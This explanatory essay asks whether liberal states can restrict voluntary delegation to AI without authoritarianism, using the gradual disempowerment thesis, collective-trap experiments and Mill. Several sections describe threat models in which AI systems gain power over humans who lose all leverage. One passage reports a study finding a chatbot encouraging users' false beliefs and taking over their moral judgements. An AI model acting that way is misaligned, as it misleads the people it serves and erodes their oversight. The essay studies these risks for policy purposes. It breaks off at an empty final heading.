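# Can liberal societies restrict voluntary delegation to AI without becoming authoritarian?

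## What voluntary delegation to AI is and why restricting it is hard for liberals

Voluntary delegation to AI means choosing to hand a task or a decision to an AI system. People use AI to write letters and answer medical questions, firms use it for hiring and pricing, and governments use it to handle casework and draft laws. Usually they delegate because it helps. Sometimes they also do it because a rival already has, and they would lose customers, money or votes by holding out. Some AI researchers argue that the sum of these choices could leave humans with little influence over their own societies. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) brought this worry to a general audience in October 2026. A liberal society that wants to slow the process has to restrict choices that its citizens make freely, and it is not obvious that it can do this and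 stay liberal.

Suppose a legislator works through bills with two aides. A rival in her party wants her seat on the budget committee and uses an AI system that reads every bill, drafts amendments and answers each constituent's letter overnight. The legislator may believe that a representative ought to do this work in person, but she buys the system anyway because her party and her voters will compare the two of them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, predicted in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that politicians who use AI for everyday business will be more effective. He also predicted that voters will feel such politicians represent them better, at least in the short run.

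### Tasks, decisions and goals

The legislator can delegate a task, a decision, or the authority to set goals. If the system summarises a bill for her, she has delegated a task, because she remains free to ignore the summary. If it chooses which constituents' complaints her office will pursue, she has delegated a decision, because its choice takes effect unless somebody steps in. If she tells it to find whatever platform will keep her in office, and then adopts that platform, she has delegated the authority to set goals, because the system now determines the aims of her work.

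In practice there is no sharp line between these. A summary that the legislator never checks can settle her vote, even though she formally delegated only the reading. A restriction that covers only "decisions" will therefore miss many decisions that are made in the name of assistance.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry. In the paper, the term means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any AI seizing power.

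Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that states and economies depend on human labour and thought, so they can neglect the people who supply them only up to a point. As Duvenaud said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

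Once machines do a job better or more cheaply than people, competition pushes managers and officials to replace the people doing it, and those who refuse lose ground to those who comply. This can happen even if no one wants the overall result.

Once this dependence is gone, the deliberate controls weaken too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content with their representation than one funded by taxes on their wages. People who earn nothing have less to spend, so their purchases influence the economy less. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, which helps shape what people want. Where an institution already rewards conduct that is bad for people, as when a news feed profits from outrage, AI systems may be better than people at earning the reward.

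In the last step, people's losses of influence in different domains reinforce each other. Voters might try to protect human jobs through the state, but firms that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion, win friendlier rules, and profit further. A loss in one domain thus makes it harder to repair a loss in another. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, the process ends with people permanently unable to command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes.

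Much of this rests on what social scientists would call a collective trap, in which each person gains by doing something whatever the others do, yet all or most would be better off if nobody did it. The legislator and her rival may be in such a trap, or they may both like the new system. Experiments can help distinguish the two cases. Even in a real trap, some people will usually prefer to keep the choice even if everyone else gave it up. A new member who cannot afford aides might be one of them.

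This argument is about the future, and nobody has measured gradual disempowerment. The version that the International Conference on Machine Learning published in July 2025, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, meaning that it argues for a view. Measuring gradual disempowerment would first require a clear definition, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even for military systems alone, no formal framework yet provides one, and that methods for detecting it would have to come after that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment, but cautions that dependence on AI need not lead there. Duvenaud's estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be gone by 2100 is a personal judgement, and it covers other routes as well.

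### Objections and replies

Perhaps the most natural objection is that delegating to a faithful agent loses nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, argues that an aligned AI, one that does what the people it serves want, could be wiser and less selfish than human officials, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. On this view, it would be good for politicians to ask such systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit asked in reply whom the government's AI is aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the humans at the top end up signing what it produces, and if it serves a particular president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship.

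The critic concedes much of this, but thinks that without misaligned AI, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few humans. The critic considers the disempowerment of everybody perhaps ten times less likely than either that or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This difference matters a lot for a theory of AI risk, but much less for a citizen deciding whether to support a restriction, since most people lose their say either way.

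The critic accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that property will also protect them, because some will still own the machines, AI advisers can invest for them, and a state can tax the AIs' earnings at more than half and pass the money on. Kulveit answered that property rights and taxes hold only while a state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more than before. Another participant in the thread, answering for Kulveit, added that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also pointed to Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as one commenter objected, English kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than quiet drift, with Parliament's side beheading one king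 and driving out another.

Economic growth may make this dispute seem unimportant, because people could become richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the human share fell to one per cent while the economy grew a thousandfold, people would be ten times richer. Duvenaud accepts that the early period could be very comfortable. He places the danger later, when land or energy becomes scarce again and an acre that feeds a family could instead run many machines. But he also told Wiblin that there was no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small income forever.

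*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to show how far the growth argument holds. Humans receive a share $x$ of all resources, and their welfare is $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $s$ is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans hold all resources and $s = 1$. To be as well off as before, they need only the share $x_h = 1/s$. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive, one per cent is enough, so the growth argument holds up to this point.

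But an AI that does not care about people will part with that one per cent only if it has a reason. The model contains two. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that the AI can produce without human help, and $\gamma$ the loss that humans could inflict if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full strength. A bargain that leaves humans better off than before AI is possible only if

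$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma.$$

When the AI does not need people ($\theta = 1$) and nobody can punish it ($\gamma = 0$), the right-hand side is zero. Growth alone does not help, because even if people need a share of only one per cent, that is more than zero. A law can help if it threatens a loss larger than the share that people need. Mohseni asks who will enforce that law once humans have lost their leverage, and the answer is either another AI or some constraint inside the AI.

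The model assumes, without proof, that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. Under the model, humans are no worse off if an AI can get what it wants without interfering with what they have. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. This case seems closest to present-day delegation, and the question becomes the old one of how owners and officials treat people they do not need.

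Even if ordinary citizens already control little, they may still have much to lose, because their rulers depend on them. Duvenaud partly agrees that they control little. He thinks voters rarely get a say where their government feels constrained or thinks the matter important enough. But even people with no vote have had some protection because their rulers needed farmers, soldiers and clerks. A commenter in the thread on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their populations, and attributed this to economic need. If that is right, citizens with weak formal powers have the most to fear from ceasing to be useful.

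The objection with the most practical force comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that the argument counts only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, so a slide towards disempowerment "without meaningful opposition" is implausible. The critic quoted above makes the related point that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond. Against this, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small losses of control may escape notice until people have already ceded their authority. Each view could be true of different institutions. In any case, Jedlička's point does not count against restrictions, because a law that limits delegation is a form of opposition.

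Together, the objections weaken the claim that people will end up destitute or dead more than the claim that they will lose influence, since a person can be rich on a dividend and still have no say. A legislature can take the loss of influence seriously, and act on an early, visible step such as AI systems deciding welfare claims, without accepting that people will end up destitute or dead.

### Why this is hard for liberals

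A liberal society here means one that lets people do as they choose unless the state can justify stopping them, keeps the state itself under law, and lets voters remove those who govern. The gradual disempowerment argument is hard to fit into this outlook because the process has no aggressor. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a future with AI systems in which "we voluntarily grant them more and more power in a vicious cycle". The legislator chose her system, her constituents prefer the quicker replies, and the vendor sold a product that works as advertised. To stop the process, the state has to overrule people who have done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. Each choice also contributes so little to the total that the person who made it can fairly ask why the law should single it out.

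Leaving delegation unrestricted could also reduce freedom. Free people hold power to account through votes, purchases and the need for willing workers, and if the argument is right, all three will weaken. Duvenaud also expects that governments would curb civil liberties if they faced millions of unemployed citizens with time to protest. So a liberal may have to weigh a certain restriction now against a possible loss of freedom later.

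### Five tests, and what "authoritarian" means

Whether a restriction is liberal depends mostly on how the state makes it, what it covers and who can challenge it. Someone drafting a restriction can check these things with five tests.

| A liberal restriction… | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| is a general rule that an accountable legislature can repeal | An elected parliament requires a human decision on every refusal of disability benefit | A minister's decree forbids one named company to use AI |
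| targets acts that affect others, not opinions | Employers may not let an AI system dismiss staff | Nobody may publish the view that AI should govern |
| is no wider than needed, and open to court review | Judges must decide sentences themselves but may use AI for research | A ban covers all software in courthouses, and no court may hear a challenge to it |
| can be enforced without general surveillance | Inspectors check a bank's records for the name of the person who decided each loan | A ban on asking a chatbot for private advice, which police could enforce only by reading everyone's messages |
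| binds the state too | The rule on dismissals covers ministries and the police | The rule on dismissals covers private firms and exempts every public employer |

One of the paper's co-authors, replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that the most worrying possibility was that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible might prevail. A government that shared this fear would be tempted to suppress the idea. Under the five tests, it may argue against the idea and regulate the handing over of power, but the test about opinions bars it from punishing people for advocating it.

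Here, a government acts in an authoritarian way when it restricts people and also prevents them from contesting the restriction, whether by ending real elections, shutting out the courts or silencing critics. This definition is narrower than the one often used in political argument, and it doesn't depend on how severe the restriction is. A law that forbids any AI system to pass a prison sentence, with heavy penalties and no exceptions, is not authoritarian if parliament can repeal it, courts can review it and the justice ministry has to obey it. Even a small fee on newspapers that use AI is authoritarian if a minister can impose it at will and waive it for friendly editors.

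A law can fail a test without being authoritarian. A rule that is somewhat too broad, in a country whose courts can narrow it, is bad but not authoritarian. A failure is more serious when it takes away people's means of correcting bad laws. A ban on judicial review does this directly, and general surveillance does it by making people afraid to organise. A law can also pass all five tests and still be foolish, because the tests don't cover whether the restriction does any good.

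The drafter should first show that people are in a trap and do not simply like delegating, since otherwise the law would only take away something they want. The next step is to find a reason for interfering that a liberal can accept, and to check that the reason and the rule would survive in court. It makes sense only after that to choose which decisions humans must keep and whether to use a ban, a tax, a disqualification, an agreement among competitors or some other instrument. The drafter then has to work out enforcement, which may require a different instrument, and consider rivals abroad whom the law does not bind. The last step is to guard against abuse by established firms that would like the rule to keep out newcomers, and by the state, on which people will already depend more than they do now if Kulveit is right about property and taxes.

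## Finding out whether people are trapped or simply prefer to delegate

One legislator may buy an AI system because her rival has one, and another because she likes it. Their purchases look the same, so a drafter cannot tell from sales figures or usage statistics whether people are in a collective trap. The two legislators differ in what they would choose for everybody, since only the first would be glad if the whole chamber gave the systems up. To learn what people would choose, a drafter has to ask them, preferably in a way that penalizes careless answers.

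### Hockey helmets

The standard example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). After a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* reported in 1969 why professionals still played without helmets. Many thought a helmet would make them less effective, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player admitted, "It's foolish not to wear a helmet", but went without one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

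Schelling used the story to introduce either-or choices with externalities, which are costs or benefits that a choice imposes on people who did not make it. His strictest version of a trap, the many-person prisoner's dilemma, has four conditions:

1. Everyone faces the same two options with the same payoffs.
2. One option is better for each person, whatever the others do.
3. Each person is better off the more of the others choose the second option.
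4. There is some number *k* such that, if at least *k* people choose the second option, they end up better off than if everyone had chosen the first, even though the rest don't join them.

A legislature can use *k* to judge whether a voluntary pledge could work. If *k* is small, a few people can help themselves without any law. If it is close to the whole population, a pledge won't help until almost everybody has signed.

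Schelling also described situations with two stable outcomes, where people get stuck at the worse one because nobody wants to move first. Once enough of them have moved, the rest follow without being forced. A law may then be needed only to get people to switch, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the temptation to defect never goes away.

Helmets may have been closer to the second situation than the story suggests. The National Hockey League required them in August 1979, but Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a statement by the league and the players' union that 70 per cent of players had already worn one in the 1978–79 season. This should not have happened if going bareheaded was every player's best choice whatever the others did. Perhaps players came to fear injury more, or perhaps helmets looked less timid as more men wore them. Either way, the trap was weakening before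 the league acted. According to EconPort's teaching page *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, the team owners had their own reason to wait, because they worried that players in helmets would look alike and be harder to market.

The helmet rule applied only to players who signed their first professional contract after 1 June 1979. Anyone who had signed earlier could sign a waiver and play without a helmet. The Hockey News reports that only a handful still played without one ten years later, and the last of them retired after the 1996–97 season. The league has since made a similar exception for helmets in pre-game warm-ups. AP reports that the warm-up rule, in force since 2022, lets players who were in the league before 2019 choose whether to wear one.

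Such an exemption spares people who built their careers under the old rules, and it removes opposition from those with the most to lose. In hockey, it also delayed full coverage by about 18 years. The delay could be much longer for AI, because firms don't retire as hockey players do. Signing a waiver also doesn't prove that someone opposes the rule. A player who wanted everyone to wear helmets could still sign, because he would keep whatever advantage he got from playing without one.

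A rule can also change what a choice means to onlookers. Schelling observed that wearing a helmet by choice may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A legislator who answers her own letters may look slow today, but she might look normal if a rule required every member to do the same. If so, people may find a restriction easier to live with than they expected before it passed.

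### A worked example

Suppose that each of 100 people can delegate some task to AI. Each gains 3 by doing so and costs every other person 0.05. Delegating pays whatever the others do, because the person who delegates keeps the 3 and other people bear the costs. If everyone delegates, each person bears the costs that 99 others impose:

$$3 - 99 \times 0.05 = -1.95.$$

A ban that costs each person 0.5 in enforcement and inconvenience leaves everyone at −0.5, which is an improvement of 1.45 each.

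If the private gain is instead 6, each person ends at $6 - 4.95 = 1.05$, so everyone prefers universal delegation to none, and there is no trap. Each person still does the same harm to the others, so a drafter cannot establish a trap just by showing that delegation harms third parties. In this example, a person is better off with the ban only if her own gain is below 4.45, and someone has to estimate that gain.

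People also differ in how much they gain from delegating. Suppose one person in the first case gains 10, perhaps because a disability makes the task slow for her without help. She ends at 5.05 when everyone delegates and at −0.5 under the ban. She is a dissenter, someone who would rather keep the restricted choice even if everyone else would give it up too.

With ten such dissenters and 90 people who gain 3, the ban raises the total from −125 to −50, but each dissenter loses 5.55. Exempting the ten makes all 100 people better off than with no law. Even if the ten pay their share of the ban's cost, they end at 9.05 each and the other 90 at −1. But everybody then has a reason to claim to be a dissenter. Schelling made the same point in general terms, writing that the best total may leave some people free to make the harmful choice, which creates the problem of deciding who they are.

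The example also shows why a pledge is fragile. If all 100 people gain 3 from delegating and 61 of them promise to abstain, each of the 61 loses 1.95 because of the other 39 and is no better off than when everyone delegated. With 62 abstaining, each comes out ahead by 0.05. But each of the 38 who still delegate ends up at plus 1.15, so every member of the pledge can see that they would do better by leaving.

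The count has to include everyone the choice affects. Schelling warned in a footnote that the people who would gain from acting together might be conspirators organising a monopoly. Law firms that use AI to undercut one another may all wish that none of them did, but this trap is a poor reason for a law because their clients benefit from the lower fees.

### Students and TikTok

In real life, nobody can read gains and harms off a page like this, but economists have found a way to measure something close to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, published in full as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) and described again in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked each student how much they would need to be paid to switch off an account for four weeks. Then they asked how much the student would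 pay, or need to be paid, to have the app switched off for every participant on campus, including themselves. Students knew that the experimenters would draw some offers at random and carry them out, so an exaggerated answer could cost them money.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User gives it up alone | must be paid $55 | must be paid $47 |
| User gives it up while the other participants are also asked to | must be paid $39 | must be paid $37 |
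| Whole campus gives it up, average user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Whole campus gives it up, non-users included | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

In the first row, which is all an ordinary study of consumer demand would report, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users, but in the third row its value is negative. Bursztyn and colleagues included a map app for comparison, and only 5 per cent wanted a world without it, against 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. This makes it less likely that students were simply complaining about technology. Among users who wished a platform gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

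Users disagree more than the averages suggest. On average, Instagram users would pay for a shutdown, but only 46 per cent would pay anything, so a minority with strong feelings outweighs the rest. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, yet only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the gap is reversed, since 57 per cent would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are closely correlated across individuals. Still, a legislator who wants to know what most TikTok users think would get opposite answers depending on the question.

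### Parents and AI for schoolwork

Some of the same economists then studied AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). Their subjects were parents of teenagers, who often decide whether their child gets a paid AI subscription. One of the two main experiments had 993 parents in the United States, and the other had 999 in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*.

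Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, for their child. They answered four times, supposing that 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI, and knew that their answer for the percentage closest to the true share would count. One in every hundred participants received a real payout. They got the subscription if their stated sum was higher than a randomly drawn bonus, and the bonus otherwise, so it was in parents' interest to answer honestly.

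Willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-point increase in use by other teenagers. It was about $11 higher in the highest-use scenario than in the lowest, a rise of more than 60 per cent.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied what parents knew. All parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high-school students who had learned with unrestricted AI scored nearly 20 per cent lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. These parents became much more pessimistic and, on average, came to expect that AI would harm skills. But they offered only 36 cents less for the subscription than the other parents did, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were more likely to favour a general rule, however, with 57 per cent preferring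 that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

A trap would produce this pattern. A parent who thinks the tool harmful still buys it, because refusing alone would leave her child behind and spare nobody else's. But parents might also pay more when other families use AI because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this explanation in two further experiments. If it were right, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI should have rated it more highly and wanted a ban less. In a sample of 200, support for a ban was about the same whether parents imagined 20 or 80 per cent use, but this proves little, since the margin of error would allow a rise of 16 points or a fall of 11. The larger experiment, with 674 parents, is more convincing. Those who heard that 80 per cent of local teenagers used AI rated the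 product about the same as those who heard 40 per cent, and were about as likely to want a ban.

In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents (46 per cent) wanted no student to use AI and yet let their own child use it. That figure probably overstates how many parents are trapped. When the researchers asked these 458 parents to explain themselves, about 20 per cent mentioned that their child would otherwise fall behind. Others said that they supervised the use, allowed it only outside schoolwork, or had no control over it. If only the parents who mentioned falling behind count as trapped, the share drops to about 9 per cent of the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues consider such counts a lower bound, because people write short answers and leave things out. The true share is presumably between 9 and 46 per cent, which is a wide range to base legislation on.

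The finding that risk information does not change demand also needs qualifying, because the warning reduced demand somewhat more in the second experiment, where parents did not read the sentence about AI's benefits. The effect was still modest. Competitive pressure may matter less when parents have not just read about what their child could gain.

### From a wish to a law

The students and parents were imagining a world without the product, but a law banning it needs inspectors and penalties, some people evade it, and it binds people who never agreed to it. The worked example represents all of these burdens as a loss of 0.5 that the ban imposes on each person, and neither experiment estimated that loss. The parents' ban question was also a yes-or-no question with no money at stake, so it didn't measure how strongly they felt.

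Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) analysed national data in which 57.6 per cent of parents of middle- and high-school students wanted materials on responsible AI use integrated across all classes. A parent could want this and still favour a ban, because she may prefer a world without AI but, failing that, want her child to learn to use it well. Given this finding, a politician who cites the ban answers as a mandate for prohibition is claiming too much. A narrower rule might also satisfy many of the same people, since the warning that moved parents concerned unrestricted AI. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a tutoring version that helped students solve problems without giving them the answers did little or no harm to later learning.

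Bursztyn and colleagues are also cautious about banning social media for adults. They find it "not obvious that such policies make sense", partly because many students in their sample wanted the platforms to exist. They would rather regulate design features that make non-users worse off, such as hiding comments from people without an account. Governments have mostly restricted children's use, as when Australia barred those under 16 from having accounts. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take time away from social media together. Readers may see this as a financial interest in the finding or as a test of whether pledges work.

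Both samples are narrow. College students are heavy users of social media and live close together, which probably makes fear of missing out worse. The parents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and about half of those who tried the main experiments failed a question on how the payment procedure worked and had to leave. The parents who remained may not resemble parents in general.

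The hardest step is generalizing from schoolwork to government. Grades are largely relative, so when one student pulls ahead others fall behind, and students can easily become trapped. Elections work similarly, as do the committee seats for which the legislator competes. But a benefits office that uses AI to clear its backlog has few rivals, and faster decisions are useful whatever the office in the next county does. If the system treats claimants badly, they suffer rather than the officials who chose it. That harm may justify a restriction, but asking officials whether they feel trapped would not measure it.

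Surveys can also miss a trap that people do not yet recognise. Parents' support for a ban rose by 13 points after they read one finding about test scores. Gradual disempowerment would do its damage later and less visibly, so people might say today that they are content to delegate and regret it in twenty years. But the drafter cannot assume they will regret it, because that assumption could be used to defend any restriction. The fair response is to give people the evidence for and against, then ask them again.

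### Delegating without checking

In many jobs, the harmful choice is to accept an AI's output without checking it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this choice. A user tries the AI, sees how often it fails, and settles into a habit. If the output is usually good enough, checking it seems a waste of effort, and the user checks again only after noticing errors. This can be sensible for one person. Hila then asks what happens when a whole population does it, under three different assumptions: people do not communicate, they take cues from those around them, or institutions set standards.

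Without communication or standards, the habits create a prisoner's dilemma. Each user saves time, but unchecked errors enter shared knowledge and everybody's standards of evidence decline. Hila calls the result lock-in, because people adapt to the new standard and it becomes hard to abandon. Professional norms and institutional rules can prevent this by committing users to check. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much checking people have given up. It is mainly useful to a drafter because it suggests a narrower rule than a ban. If the harm comes from unchecked output, a duty to check may achieve most of what a ban would.

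Real conversations give some idea of how much judgement people are handing over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements ("am I wrong?"), let the AI make personal decisions, or sent AI-written messages unchanged, and for conversations in which the AI encouraged false beliefs.

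Severe cases, in which a user systematically left moral judgement to the AI, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would therefore have at least 10,000 such cases daily. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and all three kinds of problem, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Users in these cases mostly asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and few pushed back.

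The rates also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, though the change may partly reflect who was sending in ratings. Users gave the conversations counted in these rates a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect short-term satisfaction at the expense of longer-term interests, or "a robust human desire to defer".

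Neither users who regret deferring to the AI nor users who remain happy to defer are trapped in Schelling's sense. Some users sent a message that the AI had drafted and then wrote back that "it wasn't me". They would have been better off writing the message themselves, whatever anyone else did, so they did not need a collective ban. They made a mistake that a warning or a better-designed product might have prevented. Users who remain happy to defer have a preference. The conversations provide almost no evidence about competitive pressure, because they do not record whether users would have liked everyone to stop.

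The measurements are also rough. The classifier usually came within one level of human raters on a four-level scale, but one level can separate a mild case from a moderate one. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could count regret only when the user expressed it in that conversation. Their figures are best read as evidence that people already surrender some judgement voluntarily, most often in personal matters and seldom in technical ones.

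### A checklist for a trap

A drafter can ask these questions of the people a restriction would bind. The first matters most because it separates what people want for themselves from what they want for everyone.

| Question | Suggests a trap | Suggests a plain preference |
|---|---|---|
| Would people give up delegating alone, and would they give it up if everyone did? | They refuse alone but would accept, or even pay for, a general halt | They refuse both |
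| What happens to demand when rivals delegate more? | It rises, though people think no better of the tool | It stays the same, or rises because people learn that the tool works |
| Why do people say they delegate? | They fear falling behind | The work gets done faster or better |
| What happens when people learn of a risk? | They want a rule but go on delegating | They delegate less of their own accord, or accept the risk |
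| Do people also want to be rid of similar tools that give no edge over rivals? | Few do | Many do, so they may simply dislike technology |
| Do people still want the rule once they know its cost and penalties? | Most do, and would accept it for themselves | Support collapses, or people want it only for others |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the people who delegate | Hardly anyone |

If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, as with the benefits office, the checklist cannot settle the matter and the drafter needs a different argument. The checklist is also likely to give a mixed result. If 60 per cent of people are trapped and 40 per cent are dissenters, the drafter still has to decide whether to exempt the 40 per cent, compensate them or restrict no one.

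None of these experiments included legislators, judges or hiring managers, so the evidence for a trap in government remains indirect. A parliament could start by polling its own members anonymously. It could ask each member whether she would stop using AI to draft amendments if her rivals carried on, and whether she would vote to stop everyone, including herself, from using it if that required a stated amount of extra staff and time. If most members answered no to the first question and yes to the second, that would be better evidence of a trap than the usage statistics.

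## Giving a reason for the restriction that a liberal can accept

Suppose the poll shows that most legislators would give up their AI systems if everyone else did. The drafter has then found a collective action trap, but must still explain the restriction to the member who likes her system and would vote to keep it. Liberals have offered several reasons for binding such a person, and some justify much more restriction than others.

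### Mill's nine-hour day

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill illustrated the problem with factory workers. He supposed that they could earn as much, or nearly as much, for nine hours a day as for ten, and that most of them knew it. If the usual day's wage is 10, a worker who stops at nine hours while the others work ten earns 9, assuming anyone will employ him. If everyone keeps an agreement to stop at nine, each still earns 10. But a worker who then stays for a tenth hour earns about 11, so the more workers keep the agreement, the more each can gain by breaking it.

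Mill would have preferred to leave alone the few who wanted more work and more money, since they could have both without hurting anyone if a large majority kept to nine hours. He doubted that this would last. So many would take the extra hour that the rest would have to follow, and everyone would end up working ten hours for the old wage. Workers might then get the shorter day only if the state enforced it. In Mill's view, such a law serves "to give effect to" people's judgment of their own interest, not to overrule it. He defended laws against theft in the same way, since everyone gains if nobody steals, but nobody gains by being the only one who doesn't.

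Mill wrote that nobody in Britain had demanded a nine-hour law and that, in the circumstances at the time, he "certainly should not" propose one. He considered whether wages would hold up and whether British goods would lose their markets to be questions of fact, to be settled case by case. A drafter who cites Mill in support of limits on AI likewise has to show that legislators would lose little if they all gave up their AI systems, and that they know this.

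Mill's other, less comfortable example is a plan by Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a promoter of British colonies, to put a high price on unclaimed land so that settlers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Mill defended the plan because each settler would gain if all of them waited. But other people already lived on much of that land, and Mill's argument left out their wishes. An appeal to what "everyone" wants depends heavily on whose wishes are counted.

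### The slavery contract

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) set a stricter limit. Its harm principle allows the state to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. If people who leave their decisions to a chatbot get worse at deciding, and the damage falls on them alone, the state may warn them but may not stop them. Mill exempted children, so a rule about AI in schoolwork is easier to justify than the same rule for adults.

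Yet later in *On Liberty*, Mill endorsed a rule that seems to protect adults from themselves, that a contract to become a slave is void. We normally respect a person's choice because it is evidence of what suits him, and because he can choose again if he was wrong. Someone who sells himself gives up all his later choices at once, and Mill denied that freedom includes being "free not to be free". His *Principles* extends this reasoning to other permanent commitments. People judge their interests well from present experience, but much less well when they decide in advance and cannot go back. Mill therefore wanted the law to treat such commitments with suspicion and to release people who could show good cause.

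Handing authority to an AI system resembles the slavery contract if nobody can take the authority back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, makes the same distinction. Under its definitions, a person who keeps no authority over an agent has stopped delegating to it, and the agent has become autonomous.

Most delegation today is more limited and easier to reverse. A woman who lets an AI system book her flights has handed over one chore, and she can cancel the arrangement tomorrow. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and compares people who accept the loss to contented slaves. That may be true of losing control over one's whole life, but it's hard to believe about booking flights. The philosopher Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, notes that binding commitments such as marriage are one of the ways people run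 their own lives. A theory that forbade people to give up any future options would forbid marriage too.

However, a right to cancel may have little effect in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, borrows economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that picks the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions. Mill noticed something similar about company shareholders, who could nearly always dismiss their directors but hardly ever did unless the management was flagrantly bad. A benefits office that has laid off its caseworkers may keep the legal right to switch off its AI system but have nobody left to do the work.

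The comparison also fails in a way that helps the drafter, because a man who signs a slavery contract binds himself, whereas an agency that hands its decisions to an AI system binds citizens who signed nothing. Mill needed a special argument against slavery contracts only because the signer gives away his own freedom, so restricting the agency should not require one.

The remedy is also worth copying. Courts refuse to enforce slavery contracts, and can do so without punishing anyone for signing them. A legislature could likewise void any term in an AI contract that prevents a customer or public body from taking back decisions delegated to the AI. Even this would not satisfy everyone in the liberal tradition, since the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

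### Carrying out a shared wish

Mill's argument about hours works only if the people a law binds want the same thing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health and professional work. In their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person supervised it or had the final say.

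If legislators feel the same way, they share a wish to decide their own votes, and a ban on AI-written first drafts would go well beyond that. But Wheeler and colleagues asked people about their own tasks, not about what everyone else should have to do, so the answers show personal preferences and not yet a shared wish for a law.

Members of a parliament or a profession can vote on the rule, so it is also easier to show that they share a wish for it than to show this for a whole country. Mill warned that so-called self-government is in practice the government "of each by all the rest". If there are only a few hundred members, whoever drafts the rule can find out who the others are and what they object to.

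### Preventing harm to others

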